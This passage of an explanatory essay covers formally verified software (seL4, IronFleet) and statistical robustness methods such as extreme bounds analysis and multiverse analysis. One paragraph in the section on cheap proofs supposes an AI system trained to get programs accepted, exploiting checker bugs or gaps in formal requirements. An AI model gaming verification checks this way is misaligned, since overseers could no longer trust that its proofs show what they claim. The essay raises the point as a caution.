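The record includes successes as well as failures. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls what every other program on a computer can access. Its developers proved that its code does what its formal description requires, and later that it keeps programs separate from one another. The US defence research agency DARPA tested it in practice in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), in which teams rebuilt the software of several vehicles around verified components. One was an unmanned Boeing helicopter with seL4 on its mission computer. DARPA gave a team of professional attackers control of one part of the helicopter's software and asked them to break into the rest. They could not get out of that part or disturb the flight.

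The seL4 proofs also leave things out. They assume that the hardware works as documented, and they do not rule out leaks through timing. But whether one program can take over another depends mainly on the kernel and the processor's memory protection, which the model represents or states as an assumption, while timing leaks depend on almost everything that affects the machine's speed. A proof that one program cannot take over another therefore has fewer ways to go wrong than an equally rigorous proof that no secret leaks through timing. Proofs of the protocols that Fonseca and colleagues studied have a similar advantage, because a few written assumptions cover what the protocols need from the network.

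The helicopter is only one case, and a determined attacker with more time might have done better. Even so, the attackers failed to break the separation between programs, although they started with access that a real intruder would first have had to gain.

### When proofs become cheap

The first proof of seL4 covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took its developers about 20 person-years. Few teams will do that much work to re-prove a result just to check whether it still holds with another variable added. By 2026, AI systems could write long formal proofs that a computer then checks. ARIA had expected this kind of progress when it dropped the machine-learning strand of its programme. Where inclusion fails, a team can now hope to add a variable, have an AI system attempt the new proof, and move on to the next variable in days rather than years.

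Nobody needs to trust the AI system that wrote a proof if the checker is sound and people have read what the proof establishes. That reading is easy to neglect when proofs arrive quickly. Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines of code, and the altered system still passed verification because its formal requirements did not mention duplicates. The checker can also be unsound. A bug in IronFleet's tools made them accept any program if the component that searched for proofs crashed. Fonseca and colleagues remark that such bugs matter more if the programmer is an adversary. The same is true if the programmer is an AI system trained to get programs accepted.

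In *finding bugs in raft implementations*, the software testing company Antithesis argues that code is only as solid as the assumptions of whoever writes it, whether a person or a language model. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this claim, but the 16 bugs in verified systems support it.

Faster verification also does not lead people to try to prove safety for more of the system. Verifiers originally took up to several days on some of the ACAS Xu properties and failed to finish others. The 2026 competition allows 116 seconds for each, but it still uses the same ten properties. Bak and Tran found their collisions by changing what they modelled. Their method only had to run the neural networks, so it did not need a verifier for them.

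AI systems can suggest variables to add, and some of the suggestions will be good. But every new variable needs a description of how it behaves, and the proof assumes this description is correct. For example, before a model of timing leaks could include a chip's changing clock speed, someone had to measure real chips and discover that the speed depended on the data being processed.

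## Extreme bounds analysis over every allowed list of variables

Economists can test a conclusion against thousands of models because a computer can add a variable to a regression in a fraction of a second, while adding one to a formal proof can take weeks. Extreme bounds analysis is a very strict form of this test, in which a conclusion passes only if it holds in every model that the economist's list of variables allows.

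A regression estimates how much an outcome changes with one variable while other variables, the control variables, stay the same. If the economist omits a variable that affects the outcome and is related to the cause being studied, the estimate mixes the two influences. Economic theory seldom settles which control variables to include. The economist Edward Leamer (1983) complained in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* that economists fitted "many, perhaps thousands" of models and published the ones they liked. Some added a table of alternative results, but a few alternatives cover almost none of the possible assumptions. Leamer wanted researchers to report the whole range of estimates that a stated set of assumptions could produce.

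### The procedure

The method has five steps, which Ericsson, in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, sets out in general form:

1. Choose the focus variable, whose effect is in question.
2. Choose the free variables, which stay in every regression because the economist is confident that they matter.
3. List the doubtful variables, which may or may not belong.
4. Estimate the effect of the focus variable with every allowed combination of the doubtful variables.
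5. Take the lowest and highest estimates. If the range between them includes zero, the result is "fragile". Otherwise it is "robust".

In the simplest version, each doubtful variable is either in or out, so ten of them give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regression specifications. Adding a doubtful variable enlarges the model, and a result is robust if it holds across every enlargement the list permits. The procedure also tests smaller models, so a result that holds with all the variables included is still fragile if it disappears when one is removed.

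Adding a variable to the doubtful list can never narrow the range, because every earlier regression is still included, and moving a variable from doubtful to free can never widen the range. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the economist's judgement in steps 2 and 3.

### Combinations of doubtful variables

Leamer's version allows any linear restriction on the coefficients of the doubtful variables, not just leaving variables in or out. For example, a restriction can set two coefficients equal, which amounts to replacing the two variables with their sum.

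The bounds from the simple version depend on how the data are recorded. One data set might contain exports and imports, and another exports and the trade balance. Both hold the same information, but dropping exports leaves only imports in the first and only the trade balance in the second, so the bounds can differ. Allowing every linear combination of the variables removes this difference.

This creates infinitely many regressions, but Ericsson gives a formula, due to the econometrician Trevor Breusch, that needs only two of them:

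(β̂ + β̃)/2 ± ½ √{[*s*(β̂)² − (σ̂²/σ̃²) *s*(β̃)²] × *q* × *F*}

Here β̂ is the estimated effect with all the doubtful variables included, and β̃ is the estimate with none of them. Their standard errors are *s*(β̂) and *s*(β̃), and σ̂² and σ̃² are the variances of what the two regressions leave unexplained. *q* is the number of doubtful variables, and *F* is the standard statistic for testing whether the regression fits significantly worse without them.

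An invented example shows how much the combinations can matter. Suppose that crop yield rises by 0.3 for each unit of fertiliser and by 1 for each unit of sunlight. Sunlight has nothing to do with how much fertiliser a farm uses. Tractor size does not affect yield, but it equals the amount of fertiliser plus an unrelated amount. Fertiliser, sunlight and that unrelated amount all have a variance of 1. With plenty of data, the regressions give these results:

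| Doubtful variables in the regression | Estimated effect of fertiliser |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Sunlight | 0.3 |
| Tractor size | 0.3 |
| Sunlight and tractor size | 0.3 |
| Sunlight plus tractor size, as one variable | −0.2 |
| Sunlight minus tractor size, as one variable | 0.8 |

The four ordinary regressions give the same estimate, so the effect is robust under the simple version of the test, but it is fragile under Leamer's version, where the bounds are −0.2 and 0.8. With fertiliser held constant, the sum of sunlight and tractor size is a half-accurate measure of sunlight, so its coefficient is 0.5. The sum also rises by one with each unit of fertiliser, so including it lowers the fertiliser estimate by 0.5.

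### Executions and murders in 44 states

Leamer's demonstration used data his student Walter McManus had assembled on murder rates in 44 US states in 1950 to estimate how many murders each execution prevented. Thirty-five of the states carried out executions, and nine did not.

Four variables described punishment: the chance that a murderer was convicted, the chance that a convicted murderer was executed, the typical time served, and whether the state executed anyone at all. Four more described the economy, including median income and unemployment. The paper's text mentions four social variables, but its table lists six, including the percentages of people who were young, urban or male. A regression with all of these variables gave an estimate of −13.22, or about 13 murders deterred per execution, with a standard error of 7.2.

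Leamer then imagined five researchers with different beliefs about the causes of murder, and calculated the bounds for each of them:

| Researcher | Variables always kept | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Chances of conviction and execution, time served | −22.56 | −0.86 | Robust |
| Rational maximizer | The same, with the four economic variables | −15.91 | −10.24 | Robust |
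| Eye-for-an-eye | Chances of conviction and execution | −28.66 | 1.91 | Fragile |
| Bleeding heart | The four economic variables | −25.59 | 12.37 | Fragile |
| Crime of passion | The economic and social variables | −17.32 | 4.10 | Fragile |

Each range covers regressions that treat the remaining punishment variable (whether the state executed anyone) as important and others that treat it as doubtful. A positive number means that executions increased murder, perhaps by brutalising society. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was "too fragile to be believed". He added that he had ignored the possibility that states adopted the death penalty because they had many murders.

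The five results deserve different weights. The last two researchers doubt that the chance of execution belongs in the regression. Dropping it sets the estimated effect to zero, so their ranges had to include zero whatever the data were. Only the other three researchers could have obtained robust results, and two of them did.

In Leamer's table, the eye-for-an-eye researcher differs from the right winger only in doubting that time served matters, but his text says this researcher also doubts that the chance of conviction matters. If the table is right, treating one more variable as doubtful was enough to change the verdict from robust to fragile.

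The bounds also leave out ordinary sampling error. The original estimate is 1.84 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, yet the rational maximizer's whole range lies below −10. In *How Fragile Are Fragile Inferences?*, McAleer and Veall (1989) calculated standard errors for the bounds by repeatedly resampling the data, and some were large enough that they urged caution about the verdicts. A robust result may therefore mean only that the choice of control variables is not the main source of uncertainty.

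### Four million regressions on economic growth

Extreme bounds analysis suited growth economics because economists had reported dozens of variables correlated with how fast countries grew, and theory excluded almost none of them. In 1992 Ross Levine and David Renelt tested these findings with the version of the method that tries subsets of the variables.

Every regression in the study included four variables: a country's initial income, its investment rate, its secondary school enrolment and its population growth. Each regression also included the variable under test and up to three others from a pool. To allow for sampling error, the study used the values two standard errors below and above each estimate. A variable was fragile if the lowest of these values was negative and the highest positive. Almost all the results were fragile, according to the World Bank's summary of the study. One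 exception was the link between growth and the share of national income a country invests.

Sala-i-Martin (1997) argued in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* that the extreme bounds test was too strong for almost any variable to pass. If estimates fall on both sides of zero, however unevenly, an economist who runs enough regressions will eventually find one with the wrong sign. He kept three variables fixed (income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment in 1960) and tested each of 59 others with every set of three from the remaining 58. That took 30,856 regressions per variable, at about 2,000 a minute. He estimated that letting six control variables vary, with none fixed, would have taken his computer about four years.

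Under extreme bounds, 58 of the 59 variables failed. Sala-i-Martin proposed a softer test. For each regression, he calculated how much of the estimate's probability distribution lay on each side of zero. He then averaged these figures over all the regressions, giving more weight to the ones that fitted the data better. The larger of the two averages was the variable's score, and a score above 0.95 counted as a pass. Twenty-one variables passed. A few of his results show what the two tests reward:

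| Variable | Regressions in which it is significant | Extreme bounds | Score, weighted by fit | Score, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian share of population | 100% | 0.0038 to 0.1266 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Income in 1960 | 99.98% | −0.0336 to 0.0009 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Investment in equipment | 99.97% | −0.0396 to 0.5268 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Revolutions and coups | 2.81% | −0.0377 to 0.0358 | 0.995 | 0.696 |
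| Land area | 0.02% | −0.0031 to 0.0043 | 0.532 | 0.539 |

Initial income failed the test even though it was significant in all but seven of its 32,509 regressions. Land area, which was almost never significant, also failed. Only the Confucian share of the population passed. Sala-i-Martin points out that this share is zero in most countries and mainly identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

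The softer test can pass a variable because of very few regressions, as the row for revolutions and coups shows. This variable is significant in fewer than 3 per cent of regressions, but it passes easily because one or a few regressions fit so much better than the rest that they get nearly all the weight. Sala-i-Martin warned that a close fit might be spurious, for instance when growth affects a control variable rather than the other way round. Without the weights, six of the 21 variables would have failed.

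Changing the fixed variables also changed the results. When Sala-i-Martin put the investment rate into every regression, wars and revolutions no longer passed his test, perhaps because they slow growth by discouraging investment. The number of years an economy had been open to trade now passed even the extreme bounds test, which it had narrowly failed before. The investment rate itself, which had passed Levine and Renelt's extreme bounds test, failed that test in his study, although it was significant in 97 per cent of the regressions. Their robust result therefore depended on their choices. The longer list of variables in his study may not be the whole explanation, because he also used different fixed variables and data.

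### Simulations with known causes

Real growth data cannot show which of the two tests is more accurate, because nobody knows the true causes of growth. Hoover and Perez (2004), in *Truth and Robustness in Cross-country Growth Regressions*, therefore made artificial data with causes they chose. As Hoover (2012) describes in *Hypothesis Testing in Econometric Models*, they started from real figures on 36 variables for 107 countries, picked some variables at random as the true causes, and estimated their coefficients from actual growth by regression. They used these to calculate an artificial growth rate for each country, then added random errors that resembled the real ones. They used 30 sets of causes of each size and repeated the simulation a hundred times for each set.

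They compared extreme bounds and a version of Sala-i-Martin's test with a third method, called general-to-specific search. It starts with all the variables and repeatedly removes the least significant one, putting it back if the smaller regression no longer fits properly. It runs several such searches on each of two overlapping parts of the data and keeps only the variables that survive in both.

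All the significance tests used a 5 per cent level, so a method that worked as intended would accept about 5 per cent of the false variables. The columns headed "found" show each method's success as a percentage of that achieved by somebody who already knew the right list of variables and only had to test them.

| True causes | Extreme bounds: false accepted | Extreme bounds: true found | Softer test: false accepted | Softer test: true found | General-to-specific: false accepted | General-to-specific: true found |
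|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | – | 5.5% | – | 3.8% | – |
| 3 | 0.02% | 43% | 26% | 77% | 3.9% | 95% |
| 7 | 0.15% | 13% | 29% | 110% | 4.1% | 93% |
| 14 | 0.1% | 4% | 27% | 67% | 5.1% | 82% |

Extreme bounds almost never accepted a false cause, but it missed most of the true ones, and it did worse as their number grew. With 14 true causes it found hardly any. The softer test found many more but also accepted more than a quarter of the false variables whenever there were true causes to find. (It can exceed 100 per cent because a lenient rule sometimes accepts a true variable that an ordinary significance test would miss.)

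So in these simulations a robust verdict was good evidence, and a fragile one was nearly worthless. The strict test guards against wrongly accepting a safety conclusion, which is usually the more dangerous mistake. But an engineer who required it would reject nearly every system, including the safe ones, and would then be tempted to shorten the list of doubtful variables until a system passed.

General-to-specific search did best, but Hoover and Perez were testing their own method in conditions that suited it. In *The stringent, the liberal, and the robust*, van der Deijl notes that all the true relationships in their tests were linear and that many growth studies consider far more variables. In van der Deijl's similar experiments, which had more variables and non-linear relationships, general-to-specific search was still the best at finding true causes, but it was "liberal", meaning it accepted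 too many false ones.

Every true cause in Hoover and Perez's simulations was also in the pool, so their error rates do not cover an omitted variable. Ericsson gives a simple example of one. The focus variable has a true effect of 1, the doubtful variable has no effect, and a third variable, with an effect of 1, is left out of every regression. If the third variable is unrelated to the other two, the estimated effect of the focus variable is about 1 with or without the doubtful variable. If its correlation with the focus variable is 0.5, both estimates are about 1.5. The bounds are just as narrow and the verdict is still "robust", although every estimate is about 50% too high.

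### Are the bounds only an *F*-statistic?

Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker criticized Leamer's method, partly on algebraic grounds, in *What will take the con out of econometrics?* (1985). In a discussion paper of the same title, McAleer and Pagan (1985) showed that the extreme bounds are functions of the *F*-statistic for dropping the doubtful variables, and concluded that the method gives economists no information beyond what traditional methods provide.

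The algebra is correct. The formula above gives the bounds from the output of two ordinary regressions, without a search through any others. But the bounds restate that output as a range of estimates, and someone who saw only the *F*-statistic would not know that the estimated effect of an execution could fall anywhere between −22.56 and −0.86.

A more damaging implication of the formula is that, other things being equal, the range is widest when the data most firmly reject some of the regressions that produced it. The range widens with *F*, which is large when the doubtful variables clearly belong in the regression. In another of Ericsson's examples, the focus variable has a true effect of 1, the doubtful variable has an effect of −3, and their correlation is 0.5. With the doubtful variable included, the estimate is about 1, which is correct, and with 100 observations it is more than eight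 standard errors from zero. Without it, the estimate is about −0.5. The bounds run from −0.5 to 1, so the result is classed as "fragile", even though *F* is around 675 and a value of about 4 would be enough to reject the regression that omits the doubtful variable.

Extreme bounds analysis can mislead here because it removes variables as well as adding them. In the dam example, including people's decisions to build showed that the flood risk was above the limit, and removing those decisions would put it back below. That reversal is no reason to call the warning fragile. A reversal counts much more against a conclusion when it comes from adding a variable that matters than when it comes from removing one already known to matter.

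Leamer and Herman Leonard suggested a partial remedy, which is to keep only the estimates that the data do not strongly contradict. Clive Granger and Harald Uhlig proposed another, which is to use only regressions that fit nearly as well as the full one. Either rule would exclude the −0.5 in Ericsson's example but would not help with a variable that is missing from the full regression.

### Who decides what is doubtful?

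McAleer, Pagan and Volker also objected that the bounds come from "highly arbitrary restrictions between the parameters of a model". One such restriction, on the sum of sunlight and tractor size, sets the lower bound by itself, though no farmer would propose it. An economist can also pick a favourable list of doubtful variables instead of a favourable regression. McAleer and Pagan added that this choice is arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting that Leamer wanted to end.

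Leamer's own table supports this objection, since two of his five lists gave robust verdicts and three gave fragile ones. But he printed all five, which is a partial defence because readers can look for the researcher whose beliefs resemble their own. They can't do that with a single published regression. This works only if the table includes a researcher who shares their beliefs, and few later studies report more than one list.

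Critics proposed replacing the bounds with better model-building. McAleer and his co-authors recommended starting with a general model, simplifying it, and then testing the result rigorously, much as in general-to-specific search. McAleer and Pagan applied this approach to a study of the demand for money that had used extreme bounds to assess the effect of interest rates. They concluded that the study's finding about that effect came more from a faulty method than from the data.

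Ehrlich and Liu (1999) also attacked extreme bounds analysis, in *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*. Isaac Ehrlich was defending his own result, since he had published the best-known evidence that executions deter murder. He and Zhiqiang Liu applied the method to standard models of demand, production and investment in education, where most economists think they know the answer, and found that it could make even basic economic laws look fragile. They then ran their own sensitivity analysis of deterrence, using economic theory to decide which variables to keep, and found support for the deterrent effect.

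The first half of this argument is strong, and the Hoover and Perez simulations also show that the test rejects many things that are true. The second half is weaker. Theory can reasonably decide which variables belong in a model of demand, because much other evidence supports that theory. But the economic theory of crime is itself in dispute, since the two sides disagree about whether murderers respond to the risk of execution as it predicts. In Leamer's table, the rational maximizer had already kept the variables this theory favours and found deterrence robust.

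### Leamer's reply and s-values

In 1985 Leamer answered his critics by arguing that economists already test one another's results for fragility, but haphazardly. Ehrlich's claim about executions had prompted one paper that changed the variables, another that changed the observations, and others that dealt differently with the possibility that murder rates affect the use of the death penalty. Leamer thought an organised analysis would be quicker and less confusing than separate rebuttals. This is a good argument for testing many models together, but it does not show that the two most extreme estimates are the right ones to report.

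Leamer later changed the method in a way that meets some of the objections. In *S-values* (Leamer 2016), economists no longer have to sort variables into free and doubtful. The calculation instead starts from a prior belief that each coefficient is probably near zero, without fixing how near. A tight prior pulls the estimates strongly towards zero, while a loose one leaves them close to the estimates from the data alone. Because the tightness can differ between variables, the method still produces a range of estimates.

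To limit that range, Leamer puts all the variables on a common scale. The prior variances of the coefficients then add up to the share of the outcome's variation that the economist expects all the variables together to explain. An economist can say, for example, that this share is between a half and all of the variation, without having an opinion about any single variable. Leamer uses three ranges for this share, and each gives its own lowest and highest estimates.

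The s-value is the midpoint of the resulting interval divided by half its width. It resembles the *t*-value, which divides an estimate by its standard error, but it measures uncertainty about the model instead of sampling error. The interval excludes zero if the s-value is above 1 or below −1. For the bounds in the murder study, which came from different restrictions, the same ratio is −4.6 for the rational maximizer, −1.1 for the right winger and −0.35 for the bleeding heart. The ratio shows that the rational maximizer's interval excludes zero comfortably and the right winger's only narrowly, a difference that the labels "robust" and "fragile" don't capture.

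Software for the calculation is still in use, and Cinelli (2025) released an updated version, *sValues*, in May 2025. The new method prevents economists from obtaining a verdict by relabelling a variable as doubtful, but it requires them to set aside real knowledge about which variables matter. They still choose which variables go into the data set.

In slides for a talk on s-values, Leamer (2015) described two economists. One runs a single regression and publishes it. The other arrives at the same regression after a thousand trials and publishes the other 999 as well. Leamer asked whether the final equation's reliability differs between the two cases. The data and the estimate are identical, so any flaw in the equation is present in both. But only readers of the second paper can see how the estimate moves when the control variables change, while readers of the first have to trust the author's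 choice.

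## Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Multiverse analysis is now a standard format for reporting results like the thousand regressions that Leamer's second economist published. Researchers list every defensible way of analysing their data, carry out all of them and report every result. Extreme bounds analysis varies only the control variables, whereas a multiverse can also vary how researchers measure the cause and the outcome, which people they exclude, and what kind of statistical model they fit.

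Sara Steegen, Andrew Gelman and two colleagues named multiverse analysis in 2016. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) looks back on that work. Steegen's team re-examined a study of whether women's political attitudes depend on the combination of their fertility and relationship status. They varied only how the data were prepared, using options that the original researchers had used in other papers and could plausibly have used in this one. This produced between 120 and 210 versions of the analysis, while some later multiverses contain billions.

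Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed specification curve analysis at about the same time and published it in a journal in 2020. They added a standard graph of the estimates from all the regression specifications, sorted by size, and a significance test for the whole set.

### Eight analyses of six drivers

In an invented trial, a researcher tests whether a warning device makes drivers brake hard less often. She gives the device to three of six drivers, chosen at random, and counts each driver's hard stops in the week before and the week after.

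| Driver | Device? | Hard stops, week before | Hard stops, week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| B | Yes | 15 | 9 |
| C | Yes | 8 | 9 |
| D | No | 8 | 10 |
| E | No | 12 | 11 |
| F | No | 19 | 24 |

She has three choices to make. She can compare the later counts or the changes between the two weeks. She can use means or medians. And she can keep driver F or exclude anyone with more than 20 hard stops in the later week. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses. Each estimate below is the figure for the drivers with the device minus the figure for the others:

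| Estimate | Outcome | Summary | Driver F |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | Later count | Mean | Kept |
| −6 | Change | Median | Kept |
| −5 | Change | Mean | Kept |
| −4.5 | Change | Median | Excluded |
| −3.5 | Change | Mean | Excluded |
| −2.5 | Later count | Mean | Excluded |
| −2 | Later count | Median | Kept |
| −1.5 | Later count | Median | Excluded |

A specification curve graphs the first column above a grid that marks the choices behind each point, so it is easy to see which choices matter. Here, excluding driver F always brings the estimate closer to zero. Of the three choices, only the choice of outcome widens the scope in the sense used for world models, because using the change as the outcome adds a new variable, the earlier count.

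All eight estimates are negative. If the device did nothing and the eight analyses were independent, the chance that they would all have the same sign would be 1 in 128. But the analyses aren't independent, because they all use the same six drivers. To find the real chance, the researcher supposes that the device has no effect, so each driver would have made the same number of hard stops with or without it. Chance alone determined which three drivers got the device, so she repeats all eight analyses for each of the 20 ways to choose three drivers from six.

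All eight estimates have the same sign in 6 of the 20 cases. In 4 of the 20 cases, their median is at least as far from zero as the real trial's −4. So if the device did nothing, the eight analyses would still agree on the sign 30 per cent of the time and give a median this large 20 per cent of the time, which makes their agreement very weak evidence of an effect here.

### Testing a whole curve

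Simonsohn and his colleagues tried the method on a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. As Orben recounts in *Improving Transparency*, they found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. They varied which storms to include, how to rate the femininity of a name, which control variables to use and what type of regression to run. Most estimates had the same sign as in the original study, but few were statistically significant. When the team reshuffled the data so that names could have no effect, the curves did not differ significantly from the real one.

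Reshuffling is necessary because researchers can't assume that only 5 per cent of results will be significant by chance. *Multiverse to inform neurological research* reports a curve for neglect, a condition in which people with brain damage fail to notice things on one side. Of the comparisons between neglect and poor recovery, 33.9 per cent were significant. When the data were randomly allocated, 17 per cent of 19,200 comparisons were still significant. Analyses of the same patients tend to be significant together, so one chance pattern can produce many positive results.

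Shuffling suits experiments, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. In a survey, the supposed cause is related to other things, such as family income, and shuffling would destroy those relationships as well. Simonsohn's team proposed a different procedure for such data:

1. Estimate the effect with a full regression.
2. Subtract that estimated effect from each person's outcome, which leaves data with no effect in them.
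3. Draw people at random from these data, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the old one.
4. Run every analysis on the new sample, and repeat steps 3 and 4 several hundred times.
5. Count how often these curves are as extreme as the real one.

A curve can be extreme in its median estimate, in the share of estimates with the more common sign, or in the share that have that sign and are also statistically significant. A statistically significant curve is evidence that the variables are related in at least some of the analyses. It doesn't show that the relationship is large, or that one variable causes the other.

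### Teenagers, screens and potatoes

The best-known dispute about a specification curve concerns whether digital technology harms teenagers. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski combined two American surveys and one British survey, with a total of 355,358 respondents. Previous studies of such data had reached conflicting conclusions.

The analyses differed in three main ways. They measured well-being by almost any combination of the relevant survey questions. They measured technology use by a single question (about television or social media, for example) or by the average of all the technology questions. They included either no control variables or one fixed set. These choices gave 372 analyses for one American survey and 40,966 for the other. The British survey allowed about 604 million, of which 20,004 were run.

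The median standardised coefficients were −0.035 and −0.005 in the American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. A coefficient of −0.035 means that when technology use is one standard deviation higher, well-being is on average 0.035 standard deviations lower. For each survey, none of the 500 resampled curves had a median as large as the real one, so chance alone was unlikely to explain the association. But the association was tiny, and Orben and Przybylski reported that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being.

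To give a sense of scale, they ran the same analyses for other variables in the surveys. In one American survey, the association between well-being and eating potatoes was 0.86 times as large as the one with technology use, and the association with being bullied was 4.3 times as large. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being than technology use did.

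"At most" refers to the largest of three medians, 0.4 per cent, and some parts of the curves lie well above it. For hours of social media use in the British survey, the median share of variation explained was 0.9 per cent. In the larger American survey, the median coefficient was −0.031 for social media and +0.008 for weekend television, so an average of all the activities gave little information about either.

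The critics concentrated on this averaging. In 2022 Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two co-authors reproduced the original results and then ran new curves on the same three surveys with different choices:

| | Orben and Przybylski's curves | The critics' curves |
|---|---|---|
| Technology use | Separate activities and the average of all | Each activity separately |
| Sex | Girls and boys together | Girls and boys separately |
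| Control variables | None, or one fixed set | No variables through which technology might do its harm |
| Well-being | Almost any combination of questions | Each scale counts equally |
| Median coefficients | −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032 | −0.11 to −0.24 for girls and social media |

The critics reported that, among girls, poor mental health was more strongly associated with social media use than with binge drinking, obesity or hard drug use. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) had already made a similar comparison in *Underestimating digital media harm*, writing that for girls social media was "far more important than exercise, or even than heroin use" (quoted in *Question*, a post on the Digital Wellbeing site).

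Comparing social media with heroin is as misleading as comparing it with potatoes, because a standardised coefficient depends on how common something is as well as on how much harm it does. Suppose that one girl in a hundred uses heroin and that it lowers her well-being by one standard deviation. The coefficient would be only about −0.1, smaller in magnitude than the critics' figures for social media, because the other 99 girls are unaffected.

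*Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* points out that the share of variation explained can mislead in the other direction, by hiding a risk concentrated among heavy users. If a tenth of teenagers are heavy users, and 20 per cent of them are depressed compared with 10 per cent of the rest, heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed, but heavy use explains only about 0.9 per cent of the variation in depression.

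The critics are right about the averaging. A parent who asks about a daughter's use of social media learns little from a figure that includes boys watching television. But their choice of control variables is harder to judge. In the British survey, the median coefficient was −0.068 without controls and −0.005 with them. The controls included how close teenagers felt to their parents and how they felt about school. Researchers should control for closeness to parents if unhappy homes drive teenagers online, but if social media damages family life, that control removes part of the harm they are trying to measure. Both could be true, and neither team's curves can show which matters more.

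*Social media and youth mental health* (Parry, 2024) uses simulations and specification curves to show that leaving out confounders can bias conclusions. This supports using controls in general, but it doesn't settle which controls in these surveys are confounders.

Neither camp has persuaded the other, but the critics now rely on a wider range of evidence. *The Case Against Social Media*, published by After Babel, sets out seven lines of evidence, including a 2025 survey in which 44 per cent of American parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. That figure is weak evidence, since parents read about the dispute too. In March 2026 Samantha Teague and colleagues published a review of research on digital media and child health. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) thought that even the weak associations in the review were probably too high.

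Orben now co-leads a trial in Bradford, England, that reduces young people's use of social media. A trial can separate cause from effect, which no number of analyses of the old surveys could do.

### When the options are not equally good

*A Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) argues that many researchers put options into a multiverse without asking whether they are equally good. It distinguishes three kinds of choice. Options are equivalent if there is good reason to expect practically the same answer from each, as with two sensible cut-offs for extreme values. They are non-equivalent if theory or evidence favours one, as when one questionnaire is known to be more accurate. The choice is uncertain if the options may give different answers and nobody knows which is better.

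A multiverse should include only equivalent options. If some options are worse than others, researchers should drop the worse ones. If they are unsure whether the options are equivalent, they should run a separate multiverse for each option and compare the results.

If a multiverse analysis covers five choices with two options each, and one option is better for every choice, only 1 of the 32 combinations uses the better option throughout. The median result then mostly reflects the inferior analyses.

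To demonstrate this, Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated 300 patients in whom inflammation worsened depression, with a direct effect of 0.20. Four blood markers measured the inflammation, three of them moderately well and one badly. The data also included age, pain, fatigue and a genetic measure. A mechanical approach gave 19 ways to use the markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for extreme values, or 1,216 analyses. After dropping the options they could not justify, Del Giudice and Gangestad had two ways to combine the markers and three rules for extreme values. They treated fatigue as an uncertain choice, so they ran these six analyses once without it and once with it:

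| Analyses | Number | Range of estimates | Median | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,216 | −0.16 to 0.25 | 0.01 | 27% |
| Justified options, without fatigue | 6 | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.15 | All |
| Justified options, with fatigue | 6 | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.02 | None |

A reader of the large multiverse would conclude that inflammation has no effect. In the simulation, however, inflammation and depression both caused fatigue, so controlling for fatigue distorts the estimate. The six analyses that don't control for it only slightly underestimate the true effect, because the markers are imperfect.

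Each set of six is very stable, but the sets contradict each other. We can't tell from the data which is right, because the two theories about fatigue predict the same pattern of correlations. Choosing between them requires finding out what causes fatigue, for instance with an experiment.

Del Giudice and Gangestad also criticise how Orben and Przybylski measured well-being. One of the questionnaires has 25 questions and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning about 80 per cent of the variation in scores is signal rather than noise. A single question from it has a reliability of about 0.14, and a set of four about 0.39. Noise in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else, so short versions make any harm look smaller.

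This objection is correct but probably explains little of the disagreement. If Orben and Przybylski drew their random combinations evenly from all possible combinations, most contained about half of the 25 questions. By the standard formula, such a combination has a reliability of about 0.67, which would make the association only about a tenth smaller than with the full questionnaire. The difference between −0.03 and −0.24 must come mainly from other choices.

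### What a multiverse is good for

Rohrer and colleagues agree that the three kinds of choice make sense in theory, but they expect uncertain choices to be common in practice, because social scientists seldom know what causes what. Researchers might also decide which options are equivalent based on which ones support their conclusion, and even honest researchers may end up with different multiverses.

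Rohrer and colleagues think the method works best as criticism. If a published result disappears under another analysis that its authors could easily have chosen, readers have reason to doubt it. Such criticism doesn't require a complete list of analyses, and the analyses don't even all have to address quite the same question.

A specification curve can also help persuade people. Rohrer used one in 2017 to argue that birth order has little influence on personality traits such as risk-taking. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of analyses showed no significant difference, and readers could see which analyses someone would have to pick to claim otherwise. But this works only if readers accept the list of analyses, which Twenge and her co-authors did not.

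Rohrer and colleagues are most doubtful about using a multiverse to find the right answer. In 2025, Ganslmeier and Vlandas published political science multiverses with widely differing results. Auspurg reanalysed them and found that once she had fixed a clear question, many of the models were unjustified. Those models had produced much of the variation.

Rohrer and colleagues also discuss the "illusion of probability", which Hall and others noted in a 2022 survey of multiverse graphs. This is the mistake of treating the percentage of analyses that give an answer as the probability that the answer is right. The percentage depends on how many variants of each option somebody listed. In the dam example, three of the four models put the flood risk below the limit. The engineers could have made it thirty out of thirty-one by adding models with more details about the gates, but the fourth model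 would have been just as worrying. Anyone drawing a safety conclusion needs to answer a well-justified analysis that shows too much risk, however many other analyses show an acceptable level.

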